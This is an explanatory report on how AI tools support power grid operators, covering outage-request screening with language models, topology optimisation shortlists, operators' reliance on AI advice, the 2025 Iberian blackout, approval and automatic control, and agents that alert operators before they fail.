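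European researchers have since built software on the idea. InteractiveAI is the interface, and AINETUS, from the AI4REALNET project, is the larger package that connects it to AI agents and a simulated grid. Bessa's *AINETUS* shows a screen with a zoomable live view of the network, a timeline of past events, risk notifications, and suggestions from the AI. The live view lets an operator look for trouble that has produced no notification.

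AINETUS also includes a function that tries to predict when an AI agent is about to fail. FirstEnergy's operators had nothing comparable for their alarm system. RTE and TenneT are partners. Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that LF Energy, an open-source foundation, now hosts the package. One of the two use cases behind it covers the move from simulation to real operation, including warning the operator when data are too poor for the AI to work alone. Bessa describes testing within the project but no use on a live grid.

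### Language models that read the records

Operators get some of the information they need from written records. The owner of a line or power station must send the grid's control centre an outage request before a crew can work on it, and an error in the request can cause problems on the day of the work. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan of CAISO, describes a pilot of Genie, a language-model tool from the software company OATI. Genie looks for anomalies in new requests, works out which transmission paths they affect and recommends next steps, but its suggestions are only advisory. An operator can also ask which requests might limit flow the next day on Path 66, the connection between California and Oregon. Genie retrieves the relevant records and procedures and uses them to write an answer with references, which reduces the risk of invented statements.

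According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, one component searches free-text notes for CAISO's operational keywords, another finds similar past outages, and a third writes nightly summaries. Staff tested each component separately so they could trace a false result to its source. CAISO had not yet established how long its staff needed to review a request, so it could not say how much time the tool saved.

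Khuhro (2026), an OATI executive, has since reported in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that RC West receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day, and that reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. The tool analyses over 500 requests in less than eight minutes each night. That is about one second per request, compared with roughly three and a half minutes for staff. This comparison overstates the time saved, because staff still have to read the tool's report and check what it flags, and Khuhro does not say how long this takes.

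He also describes the system as live in production, based on a presentation by Gopinathan. CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* still called it a pilot. In May 2026, CAISO said it was testing an AI tool that monitors the next day's generating capacity, while Khuhro lists a capacity display among the features now live. The tools may have developed further between these accounts, but the performance figures come from the vendor.

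References let an operator check a statement in a summary, but they don't help the operator find a request that the summary left out. When the audience at Khuhro's panel asked how to test for such misses, the panel recommended comparing the AI's results with those of established methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. That defence is weaker if people read only what the tool has flagged, so staff could also read a random sample of the remaining requests in full. If one unflagged request in a hundred contained a serious error, reading 20 a night would uncover about six in a month, enough to show that the tool was missing serious errors.

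### How much to filter

The argument for filtering alarms is that operators' attention is limited. Marot and colleagues note that newer operators focus so hard on understanding an unfamiliar situation that they may miss important new information. People also tend to seek information that will not change what they do. A screen showing every alarm can therefore leave an operator as unaware as a screen showing none, so when a storm sets off thousands of alarms, a person or a system has to filter them.

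Unfiltered alarms would not have helped FirstEnergy's operators in the blackout of 2003, because the program that produced the alarms had failed. The operators needed information that did not depend on that program, and they got some by telephone. Independent sources are therefore worth more than a longer list of alarms. One cheap safeguard is to send a test alarm at fixed intervals and have a program on separate equipment warn the operator if it does not arrive. The operator can then tell whether the grid is quiet or the alarm system has failed.

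The stronger case for raw data is that filters can fail in new situations. The grid is changing quickly enough to make some of a filter's rules wrong, so the operator needs to be able to see the unfiltered data. A merged alarm can show how many messages it contains and let the operator open it to see each message and its time. Marot and colleagues suggest showing uncertainty together with its probable cause, such as missing data or a poor forecast. They would also let an operator follow a volatile wind forecast as a regional total and have the assistant switch to finer detail as the forecast hour approaches.

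Another of their proposals is for the assistant to interrupt less, use fewer words and be easier to dismiss in tense situations. This needs more caution because, although it protects the operator's attention when there is least to spare, it also makes a hasty dismissal more likely. Dismissed tasks should therefore stay visible somewhere and return if the problem grows.

The same approach would help with the meter on line 2. The display could show "350 MW estimated, meter reads 0" instead of just "350 MW". The few extra characters would give the operator a reason to telephone the substation.

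## Choosing a remedy: how AI tools propose and operators decide

An operator who knows that a line is heading for an overload still has to choose a remedial action. Tools such as GridOptions search the many possible switching actions and give the operator a short list to choose from.

### Why nobody can search by hand

A large substation usually has two busbars, the heavy conductors to which its lines connect, joined by a switch called a coupler. While the coupler is closed, the busbars act as one. When an operator opens it, the substation splits in two, and power takes different routes depending on which lines are on which busbar. Eight lines can be divided between two busbars in 119 ways if each busbar keeps at least two.

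GridOptions covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with solar parks, and it searches among configurations with up to three open couplers. If each substation had eight lines (an invented figure), there would be about 142 million configurations for any one hour, and an operator judging one per second would need four and a half years to get through them.

On a larger grid, even a computer cannot test every option. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, count about 10<sup>19</sup> ways to combine three substation changes with two line disconnections on one TSO's grid. ToOp, an open-source tool from Elia Group (which includes the TSOs 50Hertz in Germany and Elia in Belgium), tested 768,064 candidates in three minutes.

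Operators cope by preparing remedies in advance. According to *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review by Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, control rooms normally carry out one such switching action at a time and rarely two. They therefore miss changes that work only in combination. On the grid with 10<sup>19</sup> combinations, no single split or disconnection worked, so an operator testing the changes one at a time would have rejected each of them. The simplest successful plans needed at least two splits, or one split and two disconnections.

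### From forecast to shortlist

Viebahn and colleagues describe how GridOptions turns a forecast into a list of plans. Each plan sets the configuration of the substations for every hour of the next day.

1. In the evening, the tool loads the grid model and the forecasts of generation and consumption.
2. It calculates the flows for every permitted configuration at every hour, both in normal operation and after each single loss. To do this quickly it uses a simplified calculation, known as DC load flow, that leaves out voltage.
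3. It discards configurations that break a limit and favours those that remain safe for many hours in a row.
4. It joins the remaining configurations into plans, much as a route planner joins roads. Each change of configuration has a cost, and so does a heavily loaded line. The program finds the cheapest route through the day, then changes the weights and searches again.
5. It groups similar plans and keeps a few from each group, about 20 to 30 in all.
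6. The power system software that TenneT uses in operation recalculates these plans in full, including voltage.
7. The operator compares them in a table, opens the details of a promising one, and chooses.

The costs in step 4 reflect five objectives: to keep loading low in normal operation, to keep it low after a single loss, to switch at few times of day, to open few couplers, and to change little from one configuration to the next.

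Step 6 matters because the simplified calculation can be wrong. NESO puts the calculation's typical error at 1 to 2 per cent, but it can reach about 25 per cent. When Westerbeck and colleagues ran a full check on candidates from ToOp's fast search, only 16.9 per cent passed. About a quarter failed because the overloads or the number of overloaded lines had not improved as the fast search predicted.

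In the first deployment at TenneT, the tool ran steps 2 to 5 in advance on historical days. The developers discussed the results with operators and fixed a shortlist of plans, which they could revise about once a month. Each evening, the tool only checked this list against the new forecast and displayed the results. Calculating new plans every evening would have taken too long, and operators would have had to understand each unfamiliar plan before using it. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review of the field, calls GridOptions the first decision-support tool for such switching actions in real TSO control rooms.

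### Keeping good plans that differ

An ordinary optimisation program returns the plan with the best total score. If it returned the best ten, many would probably be near-copies, such as the same split an hour earlier or later. Quality-diversity optimisation groups plans by what they do and keeps the best in each group. GridOptions does this in step 5, grouping plans by the substations they switch.

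ToOp sorts plans as it searches, using an algorithm called MAP-Elites. The algorithm divides plans among 552 cells according to how many substations they split, how many lines they disconnect, and how many connections they move from one busbar to the other. Starting from the existing grid, it makes random changes, combines parts of different plans, and scores the results. It compares each new plan only with the plan already in its cell and keeps the better one, so a simple plan can remain even if a complicated one removes more of the overload.

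On the second grid in the ToOp study, the lines would have exceeded their limits by a total of 2,637 MW, counting the worst single outage for each line. The best plan reduced this to 905 MW by splitting two substations and disconnecting two lines. Another plan reached 918 MW by disconnecting two lines without splitting any substations. The 13 MW difference is hardly more than a typical forecast error, so Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators to prefer the simpler plan, which a program that returned only the highest-scoring plan would have omitted.

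### An invented example with three plans

Suppose a line will exceed its limit by 90 MW tomorrow afternoon if another line trips, and a tool offers three plans. All the figures are invented.

| Plan | Overload left if the forecast is right | Switching actions | Overload left if there is 10% more wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 MW | 2 | 45 MW |
| B | 0 MW | 6 | 80 MW |
| C | 10 MW | 9 | 15 MW |

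Plan A is quick to carry out but leaves 30 MW to be handled by redispatch. Plan B removes the overload but depends on the forecast. Plan C holds up best if the wind rises but takes nine switching actions. An operator on a short-staffed shift might choose A, and one who expects a storm front to arrive early might choose C.

To choose automatically, a program has to turn these columns into one number. If it adds the forecast overload to the number of switching actions and counts each action as 2 MW, the scores are 34 for A, 12 for B and 28 for C, so B wins with the lowest score. If each action counts as 10 MW, the scores are 50, 60 and 100, and A wins. Plan C cannot win at any weight, because B has less forecast overload and fewer actions. C's advantage is in the last column, which this score leaves out.

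None of GridOptions' five objectives measures robustness to forecast error either. The tool keeps plans from each group, so Plan C might still reach the operator if it used different substations from the other two. But the operator would see no figure showing why it was worth considering.

Operators may need to know how a proposed action would perform if the forecast is wrong. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, planned switching actions on a simulated grid and then tested them with different wind output. They raised or lowered all wind output by 10 per cent, or raised it by 25 per cent in either the east or the west and lowered it by 25 per cent in the other. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share made the overloads much worse, and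 an operator who saw only the original forecast could not have told which ones.

### One recommendation or evidence for several options

A tool could show all three plans or recommend one. The choice affects both over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). A recommendation can anchor the operator, who then checks it less thoroughly than a colleague's idea. Checking also seems like wasted effort when the tool is usually right. An operator who has seen the tool fail, however, may distrust it even when it is right.

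Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice reduces anchoring but can lead them to rely on it too little. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence from medicine that radiologists who judged an image first made less use of AI advice, even when the AI was more accurate. Explanations do not reliably help, because people tend to accept advice more often when it is explained, whether or not it is correct.

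*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a different arrangement called evaluative AI. The program may filter out unlikely options, but it does not have to recommend one. The person picks an option to examine and asks for the evidence for and against it. An operator considering plan B would learn that it removes the forecast overload but takes six switching actions and leaves 80 MW if the wind rises. GridOptions similarly shows several plans with their figures, but its first version could not calculate the effect of a plan the operator had thought of, which evaluative AI would require.

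The best experimental evidence comes from outside grid operation. Le and colleagues asked 302 laypeople to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Each person judged 12 houses, and the AI was wrong about half of them.

| What participants saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and the evidence for it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence with the answer hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
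| Evidence for and against all three answers | 53.3% | 24.4% |

The researchers measured how often people agreed with the answer even when it was hidden. Showing participants evidence on all three answers greatly reduced over-reliance but somewhat increased under-reliance. Their confidence also better matched whether they were right, and they took no longer than the other participants.

The balance could be different for a tool that is seldom wrong. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice in 10 of 100 cases and people behave as they did in the experiment. With a recommendation, they would accept about 7 wrong answers and reject 16 correct ones, for a total of 23 mistakes. With evidence on every option, they would accept 5 and reject 22, for a total of 27. The two formats lead to the same number of mistakes when the tool is wrong about a quarter of the time. These estimates are rough because people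 would probably behave differently with a more accurate tool. The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. Rejecting a good switching plan may mean paying for redispatch, while accepting a bad one could overload a line.

Evidence can also mislead. For one house, it clearly favoured the wrong answer, and in a second, smaller experiment everyone who saw the evidence on all three answers chose that wrong answer. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions. Participants who received evidence took longer, and many engaged with it only superficially. A TSO should therefore not assume that a list of pros and cons will make operators think harder. The format looks most useful where a tool is often unreliable, for instance after a change to the grid, and where the evidence includes information that does not come from the tool.

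### Rejecting a plan and searching again

An operator may reject all the plans for a reason the program does not account for. Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, list constraints that optimisation programs cannot easily include, including the availability of maintenance staff, wear on the switches, the order of the switching steps, and the need to restore the grid after a blackout.

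A prototype from RWTH Aachen University lets an operator approve, edit, add or forbid a switching action and then rerun the optimisation. For each hour of the schedule, the operator can fix the configuration, allow only certain configurations, or leave the choice to the software. The software reuses most of the earlier calculations, so later rounds take less time.

The researchers demonstrated it on a model of the German grid over a 12-hour period. The program's first schedule kept alternating between similar configurations and needed 76 switching actions, more than they expected any TSO to accept. When they kept the same configuration for the last seven hours, the result was at most 0.5 per cent worse on the program's measure, which mainly reflects cost. They then removed another unnecessary change and replaced the action at one substation with a simpler one. The final schedule needed 10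 switching actions and scored 0.2 per cent worse than the first.

The program could not have chosen that schedule, since it used a configuration created during editing, so the person did more than select from a list. But this was a single demonstration, not a trial with operators on shift, and a program that penalized each switching action might have found a similar schedule by itself. Human feedback is easier to justify when constraints are hard to quantify, such as whether a crew is free.

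Westerbeck and colleagues do not yet describe a way for operators to send one of ToOp's plans back with a new constraint. Operators review the proposals and carry out further studies, because ToOp does not check short-circuit currents or dynamic stability. Planners at two TSOs are testing the tool. German planners spend about 45 minutes on this stage and Belgian planners aim for under 30, so ToOp has to finish within 15 minutes to leave time for review. Loading the grid data takes seven of those 15 minutes. If the software kept the data in memory, a second search could take about half as long as the first, and a German planner would have time for at least one more round.

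An operator who uses such feedback also narrows the search. Keeping one substation's configuration because it is familiar rules out every plan that would change it, including plans nobody has seen. Occasionally running the search without the operator's restrictions would show whether they exclude better plans.

### Language models as advisers

Operators could state such constraints more easily in ordinary language. *GAIA* (2024) presents a language model trained further on material about power dispatch, the work of deciding which power stations run and how much they produce. The model is meant to help staff with several dispatch tasks by answering written questions. It did better than the general model LLaMA2 on several measures in ElecBench, a set of tests for language models in this field. LLaMA2 dates from 2023, so the result is of little use for comparison with today's models, and a good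 test score does not show that operators make better decisions with the tool. The paper also claims practical benefits for decision-making, but an independent trial would be more convincing.

Newer advisory agents can run other software, such as a power flow simulator, and use the results in their answers. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, warn that errors can accumulate over these steps. They name inadequate human oversight as a recurring gap in power systems, vehicles, computing and communication networks.

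A language model would be easier to check if its role were limited. Suppose an operator types that a crew will be working at a substation until noon. The model could turn this into a constraint, show it to the operator for confirmation, and pass it to an optimisation program. Load flow software would calculate the effects, and the language model would only describe them. If the language model misread "until noon" as "after noon", the operator could notice the mistake before the optimisation began. Agents that carry out their own proposals raise further questions about approval and authority.

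### How much the operator really decides

Operators make the final choice when they use GridOptions, but the designers' settings determine what they can choose from.

| Setting in the first version of GridOptions | What the operator does not see |
|---|---|
| Changes to substations only | Redispatch and line disconnections |
| Nine substations | Remedies elsewhere in the grid |
| At most three open couplers | Plans that split four or more substations |
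| No objective for forecast error | Which plans are robust |
| A fixed shortlist | New plans suited to an unusual day |

The first of these limits can be important. In simulations by Fuxjäger and colleagues, plans that used only switching left 5.2 per cent of the original congestion. A balanced mix of switching and redispatch left about 0.4 per cent and needed a fifth as much redispatch as plans without switching. An operator can add redispatch to a GridOptions plan afterwards, but the switching plan that looks best alone may not be the best one to combine with redispatch.

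Scores also reflect judgements about risk. ToOp's score counts each line that would be overloaded after a single loss as 50 MW of overload, and each line overloaded in normal operation as 200 MW. One of the two TSOs also penalises plans that make a busbar failure more dangerous, while the other currently does not. Westerbeck and colleagues expect the scores to change during the trials. Operators may therefore still influence them, but not on the evening they choose a plan.

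Bannmüller, Arowolo and colleagues (2026), in *Which Model Belongs in the Loop?*, tested how much the score matters. By default, ToOp looks for plans that reduce overloads with power station output held fixed. But the TSO will then use redispatch to remove the remaining overloads, and a smaller overload can cost more to remove. For example, a cheap power station nearby might relieve a 30 MW overload, while a 20 MW overload elsewhere might require large changes at expensive power stations.

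The researchers used 50 congested situations on a standard test grid with 118 nodes. The top-scoring plan often made redispatch more expensive than it would have been without switching. The full set of plans usually included cheaper ones, so its diversity gave a well-informed operator a chance to choose a better plan than the top-scoring one. On a second grid, with 793 nodes, none of the plans reduced the cost, so no choice among them could have improved on not switching.

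A different score, which calculated the cheapest redispatch for each plan, worked better on both grids, even with the simplified physics. Using the full physics to measure overloads did not solve the problem. The study used test grids and left out the N-1 rule, so the size of the effect on a real grid is unknown. The results still count against the idea that a human's final choice makes up for starting with a poor objective.

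The claim that the operator decides is more accurate if the operator can see how the tool limited the options. The screen could list the substations and kinds of action that the search covered. It should also include the option of doing nothing, as GridOptions does, and show the expected redispatch cost of each plan. TSOs could add the operator's own plan to the comparison and regularly run a wider search overnight to see which options the usual limits exclude.

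Existing products make such comparisons difficult. NESO interviewed six vendors and nine TSOs and found that the interfaces, designed mainly for support staff, fall well short of what control room operators need. It also reported that the tools work with much less context than operators have. Most lack a full connection to the control room's software, so vendors maintain a separate model of the grid. If that model is out of date, a plan may depend on a breaker that is out of service.

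NESO found operators open to AI that helps with their tasks, so they were not the main obstacle. Thirteen TSOs use the tools in some form, and one in North America has used them to save 100 million dollars in congestion costs. In most cases, however, support staff run the calculations and advise the control room. If a support engineer telephones with only one plan, operators receive a single recommendation instead of the varied list the tool produced.

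## Carrying out actions: approval, automatic control and legal authority

Once an operator has chosen a remedial action, the operator, a machine or both together can carry it out. The right arrangement depends on how much time is left and on what happens if the operator does not respond.

### Who acts, and what happens if nobody answers

| Arrangement | Grid example | If the operator does not respond |
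|---|---|---|
| The operator executes | An operator connects a shunt reactor, a large coil that lowers the voltage | Nothing happens |
| The operator approves and the machine executes | An operator confirms a prepared switching sequence, and the control system opens the breakers in order | Nothing happens |
| The machine executes unless vetoed | Software plans to reduce wind output at 14:20 and sends the order unless the operator cancels it | The action goes ahead |
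| The machine executes and reports | Relays disconnect customers when the grid's frequency falls too low | The action has already happened |

The wind farm example is invented, while the other three describe ordinary practice.

If nobody answers a request for approval, the software does not act. This is better when a wrong action would do more harm than a late one, as with disconnecting customers. With a veto, the software acts at the end of a countdown unless the operator stops it, so the veto only helps if the operator sees the countdown. A veto suits cases where delay is dangerous and the action is easy to undo, such as connecting a reactor, which an operator can disconnect a minute later.

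Operators can also give approval in advance. Some protective schemes stay inactive until an operator judges that conditions, such as an approaching storm, justify arming them. Once armed, they act without further approval and respond faster than an operator could.

### The time budget

A control room can estimate beforehand whether approval will fit into the time available:

margin = time to limit violation − (detection + study + decision + switching)

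Detection is the time until the operator notices the problem. Study is the time spent calculating what each remedy would do, and switching includes any telephone calls as well as moving the equipment. If a line is already overloaded, the deadline is the moment it disconnects.

The table compares a slow overload with a fast cascade. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulated grid in which an overloaded line disconnects after about 15 minutes. The 78 seconds is roughly the time operators had during the 2025 Iberian blackout. The other figures are invented.

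| | Slow overload | Fast cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Time to limit violation | 15 min | 78 s |
| Detection | 1 min | 20 s |
| Study | 5 min | 60 s |
| Decision | 3 min | 20 s |
| Switching | 3 min | 30 s |
| Margin | 3 min | −52 s |

In the slow case the operator can study the options, choose one and carry it out. Rejecting the plan and searching again would take another eight minutes, so the operator has time for only one round. The figures are also averages, so the margin will sometimes be smaller. If one study in ten takes ten minutes, the operator will act two minutes late in that case. A TSO should therefore calculate the time budget with slow times rather than averages.

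Automating the switching saves at most three minutes here. Preparing the study in advance could save more, which is one reason operators work out remedies before a shift. In the fast case, an operator who skipped the study would have eight seconds to spare, enough for perhaps one switching action if they already knew which one to take.

When the margin is negative, the TSO can either automate the response or act earlier, while the problem is still developing slowly. The Iberian blackout shows that both are difficult.

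### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European TSOs, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the event the first of its kind because excessive voltage caused the cascade. In most earlier cascades, including that of August 2003, overloaded lines tripped one after another.

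Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, a component of alternating current that equipment can produce to raise the voltage or absorb to lower it. Shunt reactors absorb it, as did Spain's wind and solar plants. Under the rules of the time, the plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose.

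The timeline draws on the panel's findings and on the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | Power and voltage begin to oscillate |
| 12:04 | Spanish operators contact the French TSO and start disconnecting reactors, because the voltage has dipped |
| 12:07–12:08 | They connect five more lines to damp the oscillation |
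| 12:19 | A second, larger oscillation begins and lasts just over three minutes |
| 12:26 | They ask for a power station that needs an hour and a half to start |
| 12:26–12:28 | They connect five reactors, because the voltage is now rising |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb across the whole network |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
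| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW starts to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stops carrying power |

Until 12:30, people were making decisions at a pace they could manage. The operators followed a protocol they had agreed with France, connecting extra lines and reducing exports. This calmed the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because it left each line with less to carry. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a lightly loaded line produces more reactive power than it absorbs.

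The government's report lists eight shunt reactors that operators disconnected between 12:04 and 12:24, while the voltage was dipping. By 12:28 they had reconnected three of these and connected two others. The report does not list the other five as reconnected. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected when the final voltage rise began. Operators had to switch the rest by hand and did not have time to do so.

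The operators also had little warning. At one substation the voltage rose from 413 to 428 kilovolts in 57 seconds, but this was still below the Spanish limit of 435. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) records 417.9 kilovolts on the high-voltage side of the transformer near Granada when it tripped. The excess voltage was on the other side, in equipment belonging to the power producers. pv magazine reports that operators also could not see in real time how far the reactive power from generators fell short of what the system required. An alarm set at 435 kilovolts would have sounded at about the point where power stations were entitled to disconnect.

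Automating everything except the operator's approval could have worked only if the controller had detected the danger almost at once and the operator had been ready to respond. Suppose the controller had taken two seconds to detect the voltage rise and select the reactors, the operator had taken 20 seconds to approve, and the switching had taken one second, for a total of 23 seconds. If this process had started at 12:32:00, it would have finished 55 seconds before the cascade became unstoppable at about 12:33:18. If it had started after the trip near Granada, when only 21 seconds remained, it would have finished two seconds too late.

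Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel recommends switching reactors automatically. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but they do not isolate manual switching as the cause. Several conventional power stations had also absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and some plants disconnected at lower voltages than they should have. Automatic switching would not require AI, since a controller that compares a voltage with a threshold would be enough.

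Even such a controller needs careful settings. During the second oscillation, the voltage at one substation swung by up to 23 kilovolts about every five seconds. A controller that reacted immediately might have connected and disconnected the same reactor repeatedly. If it waited until the voltage had stayed high for ten seconds, it would ignore such swings and still have 68 seconds of the final minute and a quarter to act. Bialek notes that certain transformers, which can adjust the voltage automatically, have built-in delays for this reason, and that these delays contributed to the slow response.

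Fast automatic action can also make a disturbance worse. As the frequency fell, relays disconnected customers as designed, which normally helps by bringing consumption back towards generation. But the disconnections also removed equipment that was absorbing reactive power and reduced the flow on the lines. According to Bialek, the voltage rose further and more power stations tripped. Engineers had designed the scheme for falling frequency but had not prepared it for high voltage, and no operator had time to stop it.

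In Spain the voltage stayed more than 10 per cent above its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the final report that a legal blog reproduces in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). That was too short to count as a voltage violation on the European scale for classifying incidents, which requires violations in this range to last more than 30 seconds.

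Decision support might have been more useful earlier, in the ten minutes between the end of the second oscillation at 12:22 and the final rise. A tool that calculated the combined effect of the new lines, the lower exports and the missing reactors could have given operators a reason to connect more reactors, though nobody has shown that it would have changed the outcome. Enlit World reports that the panel wants TSOs to keep larger dynamic reserves and set suitable alarms for rapid voltage changes, which would also let operators do some of the work while they still have time.

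### When approval becomes a formality

Even when an operator has enough time to review a proposal, approval is a formality if the operator would have approved anything the tool proposed.

One cause is the volume of requests. If a tool sends 40 requests in an hour and each takes three minutes to check, the operator would need two hours to check them all. The operator would therefore have to approve half of them unchecked or spend only half the necessary time on each. A second operator would solve this only if both did nothing but check requests.

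Another cause is that the operator's evidence can come from the same source as the proposal. As in the five-step overload example, a failed sensor can produce both the warning and the reading on the screen, so comparing them does not show the operator whether the warning is correct.

Operators can also be reluctant to reject a plan. An operator who rejects the only plan still has to deal with the overload, with less time left. If the rejection turns out badly, the operator has to explain it, whereas an operator who accepted a bad plan can blame the tool. Showing a second workable plan, or a safe fallback, makes it easier to refuse.

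A high approval rate does not prove that operators have stopped checking, because operators should accept most of a good tool's proposals. Approval time is better evidence. If a plan takes two minutes to read and operators usually approve it in five seconds, they are not reading it before they approve it, but they may have studied it an hour earlier. A TSO should therefore ask them before drawing conclusions.

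Adding another person to the approval does not necessarily help. The framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues includes a regulatory officer who checks whether decisions comply with established standards. This could work for a next-day plan. In the slow overload above, however, the margin is only three minutes, so a five-minute check would make the action two minutes late. The officer would have to check the tool's rules beforehand instead.

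Operators can also give software permission in advance. At the start of a shift, an operator might allow it to connect reactors at five named substations whenever the voltage stays above 420 kilovolts for ten seconds, until 18:00. The operator makes one decision instead of dozens and has time to think about it. The software then acts and reports what it has done. The permission needs an expiry time because a rule that was sensible in the morning may not suit the grid after a line has gone out of service.

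### Agents that have to call the operator

An automatic system will sometimes encounter a situation it cannot handle, and it should hand over control before it fails. RTE's "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions invite programmers to train agents to run a simulated grid, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. In 2021 the organisers began requiring agents to warn a human operator.

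Each agent ran a grid for 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. It could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions and also change generation. An opponent program disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. If the agent predicted that its own actions would fail, it could raise an alarm naming one of three regions.

Marot and colleagues gave the imaginary operator an attention budget of at most three points to discourage constant alarms. Each alarm used one point, and the budget recovered at 1.5 points a day, so an agent that had used up the budget had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another alarm. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the grid failed, and 35 minutes was ideal. The organisers reasoned that an operator with less than ten minutes could no longer study the problem. An agent gained 100 points on its score for the week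 if it avoided failure, and lost 200 if the grid failed without a valid alarm.

| | Best agent | Second-best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed without failure | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

The best agent searched up to four steps ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence of actions that would relieve the overload. The runner-up raised alarms more readily when lines were overloaded, so it used up its attention budget more often. Both missed failures that occurred soon after the opponent disconnected an important line.

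A valid alarm could still direct the operator to the wrong region, which reduced the score by a third. The published scores imply that only one of the nine valid alarms named the right region, fewer than guessing would have. The best agent raised roughly 80 alarms over the whole test and caught five failures with them. The other alarms were not all useless, since the agent may have found a solution after raising them, but an operator would have had to investigate each one.

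In a separate test, the organisers attached simple alarm rules to two other agents and counted the successful alarms in 24 monthly scenarios.

| | Agent that does nothing | Agent that takes corrective action |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when a line is out and another is overloaded | 14 | 10 |
| The same, plus a check of what further losses would do | 21 | 13 |

Failures were easier to predict for the agent that did nothing than for one that solved the simple problems. The more capable agent fails only on complicated problems, and a simple rule for predicting failures gives many false warnings about problems that the agent then solves. This complicates handover, because a more capable agent will call the operator less often and with harder problems, and may give less warning.

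No operator took part in the competition, so the results show how well the agents predicted their own failures, but not whether a person could have prevented the blackouts after receiving the alarms. The budget is a plausible way to make a program raise alarms sparingly, but a real operator's attention does not recover at a fixed rate, and one long telephone call can use up more of it than three alarms.

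The ten-minute minimum also excludes events like the last phase of the Iberian blackout, where an alarm at 12:32 would have come too late to count. A warning at 12:03, when the first oscillation appeared, would have been close to the ideal time, but nobody could have known then that this oscillation would end differently from earlier ones.

### The Autonomy Degradation Workspace

In a handover, the system must call the operator in time, and the operator must understand what the system requires of them. In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg propose a design to support this understanding, based on the six levels of cognitive control. Their example comes from air traffic control, but they expect the design to suit any field in which operators work with highly autonomous systems.

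In their scenario, software keeps aircraft apart while the controller works on goals and longer-term plans. Two aircraft are on conflicting routes. Turning one slightly to the right would be most efficient, but would bring it closer to the neighbouring sector than the rules allow. The software has no authority to ask the neighbouring controller for an exception, so it consults its own controller in four steps:

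1. The software recognises that it needs help.
2. It decides whether to ask, when to ask and how to put the question.
3. The controller reads the question and responds.
4. The software turns the response into instructions and carries them out.

The wording of the software's request affects how much work the controller has to do. The software asks for permission to fly the aircraft 1.7 nautical miles closer to the boundary than the rule allows, and adds that it has detected no conflicting traffic there. The controller only has to weigh the rule against efficiency, which is the kind of decision they are already working on. If the software asked whether the aircraft should turn left or right, the controller would have to look up the routes and compare them.

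The same could be done on a grid. Suppose a TSO prefers to keep lines below 90 per cent of their limit, but the software can avoid an expensive redispatch by letting one line reach 94 per cent for 20 minutes. The software would do better to show the operator how much money this would save and ask whether the higher loading is acceptable than to list breakers and ask which to open.

The software times its questions by a similar logic. Each question has a deadline for the answer and a fixed minimum period for the controller to think. It also has an earliest time for asking, because a problem far in the future may never occur. Within these limits, the software waits until the controller is free, which it estimates from eye tracking and from how the controller is using the system. In a grid version, an answer might be due at 14:30, with a minimum of five minutes and an earliest time of 14:00.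 If the operator is on the telephone until 14:10, the question appears at 14:11. If the call lasts until 14:26, less than five minutes remain, so the software orders the redispatch without asking.

This works only because an acceptable second choice exists. Nylin and colleagues restrict the design to non-critical situations, where a missed answer reduces efficiency but does not endanger safety. Alarms and backup systems have to handle critical situations. The design therefore does not help in the last minute of a cascade, but it could remove many small interruptions before one.

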